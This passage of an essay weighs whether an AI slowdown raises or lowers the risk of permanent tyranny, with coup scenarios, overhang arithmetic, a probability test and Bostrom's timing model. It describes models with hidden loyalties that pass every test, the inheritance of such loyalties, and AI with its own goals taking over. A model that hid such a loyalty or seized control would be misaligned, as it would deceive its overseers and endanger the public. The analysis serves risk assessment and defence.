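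A head of state could openly order AI systems built to obey only him, for example when automating the army. A company's chief executive could hide a loyalty to himself in a model, so that it passed every test but still served him when he needed it. Because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, the model could pass this loyalty on to later versions, and the armed forces might eventually buy one. The leaders of an AI project could also keep the best systems to themselves, giving them the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, and nobody else would know what they asked the systems to do.

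A race would probably make all of this easier. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, so AI might take over soldiers' jobs before anyone had settled which orders it should refuse. They also expect more secrecy, which would make public debate about AI harder and could help hide a plot. However, the danger is greatest with AI that can replace most soldiers and officials and that its makers can control.

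### A decisive lead

The winner of a race might also dominate other countries. Rendall and colleagues think a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. They quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. At that rate, a country six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of ordinary technological progress, though it would still have to build the weapons.

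Some analysts fear that such a country could locate its rival's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence, and so stop worrying about nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence had designed them. Others expect spies to steal the leading country's methods before it can benefit much from them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues find this fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator inside the United States.

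They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and note that even the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. But China might start racing if American leaders keep insisting that it already is. So the risk of lock-in without a slowdown depends partly on what governments believe about each other, and a one-sided attempt to hold China back could increase that risk.

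### What institutions could do with more time

Some protections against an AI-enabled coup take time to prepare. Davidson and colleagues want developers to test models for hidden loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and share access to the strongest systems among several independent bodies. Armies could also buy AI from more than one company, so that one compromised model would not control everything. Legislators would have to write rules for these measures, and auditors would have to learn how to check compliance. A delay of a few years could make a large difference if these groups used it well.

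In *Pause For Thought* (2023), an account of the online debate in which Barnett and Belrose took part, Scott Alexander is sceptical of pauses that have no plan for using the time they gain. He contrasts a fixed six-month pause with a "regulatory pause", which would last until a monitoring agency was ready. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is close to a regulatory pause. The bill would create a new institution, but it would mainly check AI for danger and might do little to prevent a coup.

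Another participant, Quintin Pope, argued that AI concentrates power by default, because AI systems may be more loyal than human subordinates and let people turn money and authority into intelligence more efficiently. He said he would support rules that helped small developers catch up or restricted uses of AI that concentrate power, but he opposed rules that would leave a few supposedly safer companies in charge. If he is right, a pause that changes nothing else would only postpone the problem. Carlsmith calls it "quite unobvious" whether some kinds of slowdown would reduce or increase the concentration of power.

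### The overhang

The best-known argument that delay could make matters worse is that it would create an overhang of unused chips and methods. As Alexander explains it, chips would keep improving almost as fast during a pause, and when it ended, every company would rush to train models on them. AI would then improve in one jump instead of gradually, and researchers would lose the chance to find problems in weaker systems first. Belrose opposed a pause partly because she feared such a jump.

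A sudden jump could also concentrate power. The gains would go first to whoever had the most chips ready, and competitors, courts and voters might have weeks rather than years to respond.

Suppose a three-year halt stops large training runs but allows chip-making and research to continue. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 2.3-fold during the halt. If better methods halve the compute needed every 16 months, half the speed that Carlsmith cites, they multiply effective compute by a further 4.8 or so. When the halt ended, a developer with the same budget could train a model with about 11 times as much effective compute as before.

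Even then, AI would be no more capable than it would have been without the halt. People would have had three more years to prepare, but less experience of living with increasingly powerful systems. The preparation that Davidson and colleagues recommend seems useful either way. Other problems may become clear only once people use the systems.

Regulators could reduce the jump by raising the limit on training gradually. A limit that doubled every three and a half months would spread the elevenfold increase over about a year. They could also restrict chip production, as MIRI's draft treaty allows, or let monitored development continue slowly, as in Plan A. But Belrose, in a list of objections reprinted in *Pause For Thought*, predicts that ending a pause would become a bitter political dispute. She also expects countries that had not paused to catch up, which would pressure the others to end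 their pauses quickly.

### A simple test

Let *b₀* be the chance of lock-in without a slowdown. Let *q* be the chance that the slowdown's own authority becomes permanent, and *b₁* the chance of lock-in after a slowdown that ends as planned. The total risk with a slowdown is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b₁*, because lock-in can come from the authority itself or from what happens after it has gone. A slowdown therefore lowers the risk only if

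*q* + (1 − *q*)*b₁* < *b₀*

which is the same as requiring *q* to be less than (*b₀* − *b₁*) / (1 − *b₁*). If *b₁* is as high as *b₀*, no authority is safe enough. "Permanent" here means lock-in, not just entrenchment.

Suppose *b₀* is 10 per cent and *b₁* is 7 per cent. The slowdown then lowers the overall risk only if *q* is below 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3.2 per cent. If *q* is 2 per cent, the overall risk falls from 10 per cent to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.07, or about 8.9 per cent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the enforcers would never give up power, the overall risk rises to about 11.7 per cent, even though the slowdown makes the later world safer.

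These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no published estimates of the three terms. Caplan's guesses about a lasting world totalitarian government are the closest. His figure for a world that keeps its independent countries is far below the example's limit on *q*, and his figure for a single world state is far above it. But his figures cover a thousand years and are not about slowing AI.

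Alexander would presumably give *q* a very low value, since he thinks it "silly to worry about world dictatorships" here. He expects treaties to fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work, and he thinks voters would abandon a ban that interfered with their laptops. David Manheim, another participant in the debate, noted that no treaty so far has led to global tyranny. This is some evidence for a low *q*, though past treaties didn't have to control anything as valuable as AI.

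Alexander puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. Without AI, he thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that within a century people will be dead or living in a society in steep decline. He includes rising totalitarianism among the causes of that decline but does not give it a separate probability, so his odds do not measure lock-in risk.

The test also ignores the possibility that a slowdown collapses. Suppose the chance of collapse is 30 per cent, and the chance of lock-in after a collapse is 12 per cent, because an overhang has built up and authoritarian states that cheated have gained ground. With *q* at 2 per cent and *b₁* at 7 per cent, the total is 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.12 + 0.68 × 0.07, or 10.4 per cent. This is slightly worse than no slowdown, so weak enforcement can be dangerous even when the authority is very unlikely to become permanent.

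### How long a slowdown should last

The length of a slowdown changes *q* and *b₁* but not *b₀*, which describes a world without one. *q* rises over time because each year gives officials another chance to make their power permanent. It may rise faster later if, as Barnett argues, enforcement has to reach ever smaller computers. *b₁* probably falls quickly at first, while institutions adopt the easiest protections, and then more slowly. A large overhang could make *b₁* rise again.

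The table assumes that the authority has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming permanent, and that *b₁* starts at 10 per cent and falls towards 6 per cent, halving the remaining gap every two years.

| Length of slowdown | *q* | *b₁* | Total risk of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.0% |
| 1 year | 0.5% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| 3 years | 1.5% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
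| 10 years | 4.9% | 6.1% | 10.7% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 6.0% | 15.0% |

On these assumptions, a slowdown of about three years is best, and one longer than about eight years is worse than none. But if the authority's yearly chance of becoming permanent were only 0.1 per cent, a slowdown could last more than 40 years before it did net harm. The case for a long slowdown therefore depends heavily on how well the law and rival powers can restrain whoever enforces it.

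A long delay also means that people who might have benefited from superintelligence die before it arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and asks what timing would be best for people who are already alive.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. The model compares launching immediately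 with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept such risks when waiting could reduce them.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. An early launch is better if research is very fast, because the system soon becomes safe, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. Intermediate rates justify the longest delays. A medical breakthrough that greatly slowed ageing would also justify waiting longer, because fewer people would die during the delay.

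The best time for a pause may be after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers get access to the finished system, to stay fairly fast for about a year, and then to slow down. He advises developers to reach AGI quickly but deploy it slowly ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), and he would base the length of the pause on the results of safety tests. Alexander describes a similar "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI became dangerous and end before less careful rivals caught up.

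This timing seems good for safety research but politically dangerous. During the pause, one developer might have a working AGI that nobody else could use, the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, and a respectable reason for not sharing it. Several bodies would need to have control over access before the system was finished, because they might not be able to demand that control afterwards. An earlier pause would avoid giving anyone such a tool, but on Bostrom's account researchers would learn less from each month of the pause.

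Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timing. The paper covers only people now alive, though he told a reader that he would not endorse that restriction, all things considered. Counting future generations generally favours a longer delay, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

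In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The criticism is partly fair, since Bostrom often favours reaching AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive. But Bostrom also recommends a pause before deployment in many of his scenarios, and companies in a close race might be unwilling to pause.

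### Extinction against permanent tyranny

A slowdown that makes permanent tyranny somewhat more likely could still be worthwhile if it makes extinction much less likely. Let *w* be how bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction, so that *w* is 2 if tyranny is twice as bad. The slowdown is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than *w* times the amount it raises the risk of permanent tyranny.

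In the earlier example with *q* at 5 per cent, the slowdown raised the risk of lock-in by 1.65 percentage points. If it also cut the risk of extinction by 5 points, only someone who thought tyranny more than three times as bad as extinction should reject it. If it cut that risk by just 1 point, anyone who thought tyranny more than about 60 per cent as bad as extinction should reject it. A long delay would also offset some of the benefit by leaving more time for existential catastrophes unrelated to AI. At the 0.1 per cent a year that Carlsmith assumes for these, ten years of delay would add about 1 percentage point of risk.

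People disagree widely about *w*. The essay on draconian measures would put it above 1 in some cases. One reason to set it lower is that a regime that looks permanent may still fall, as the Soviet Union did, whereas extinction is irreversible. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule too easily, either because they consider it much less bad than extinction or because they doubt anyone could control superintelligence. He does not think either reason justifies ignoring it.

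Bostrom's model is a poor guide to this choice because it multiplies years of life by their quality, so very long lives outweigh almost any loss of freedom. Suppose life under a permanent dictatorship were half as good as life now but lasted 1,400 years. His simplest formula would then favour launching superintelligence even if the risk of it killing everyone were as high as 94 per cent. Few people who value freedom would accept that bargain. His later models give less weight to very long lives, but they do not include tyranny either.

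Reducing the risk of extinction can also raise the overall chance of lock-in, even if survivors are no more likely to live under a dictator. If a race has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction, and one in eight of the futures in which people survive ends in permanent tyranny, the overall chance of tyranny is 10 per cent. A slowdown that cut the risk of extinction to 4 per cent and changed nothing else would raise the chance of tyranny to 12 per cent, and so would fail the simple test. Applying the test only to futures in which people survive, and counting extinction separately, avoids this mistake.

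Fear of tyranny can increase the risk of extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Those officials might then accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they thought falling behind a rival would be worse. If two governments reasoned this way, each would give the other more reason to fear falling behind.

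An AI-enabled coup could also make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. AI with goals of its own might then take over instead. Safeguards against such coups, such as testing models for hidden loyalties and keeping humans in command of weapons, could therefore reduce the risks of both tyranny and extinction, with or without a slowdown.
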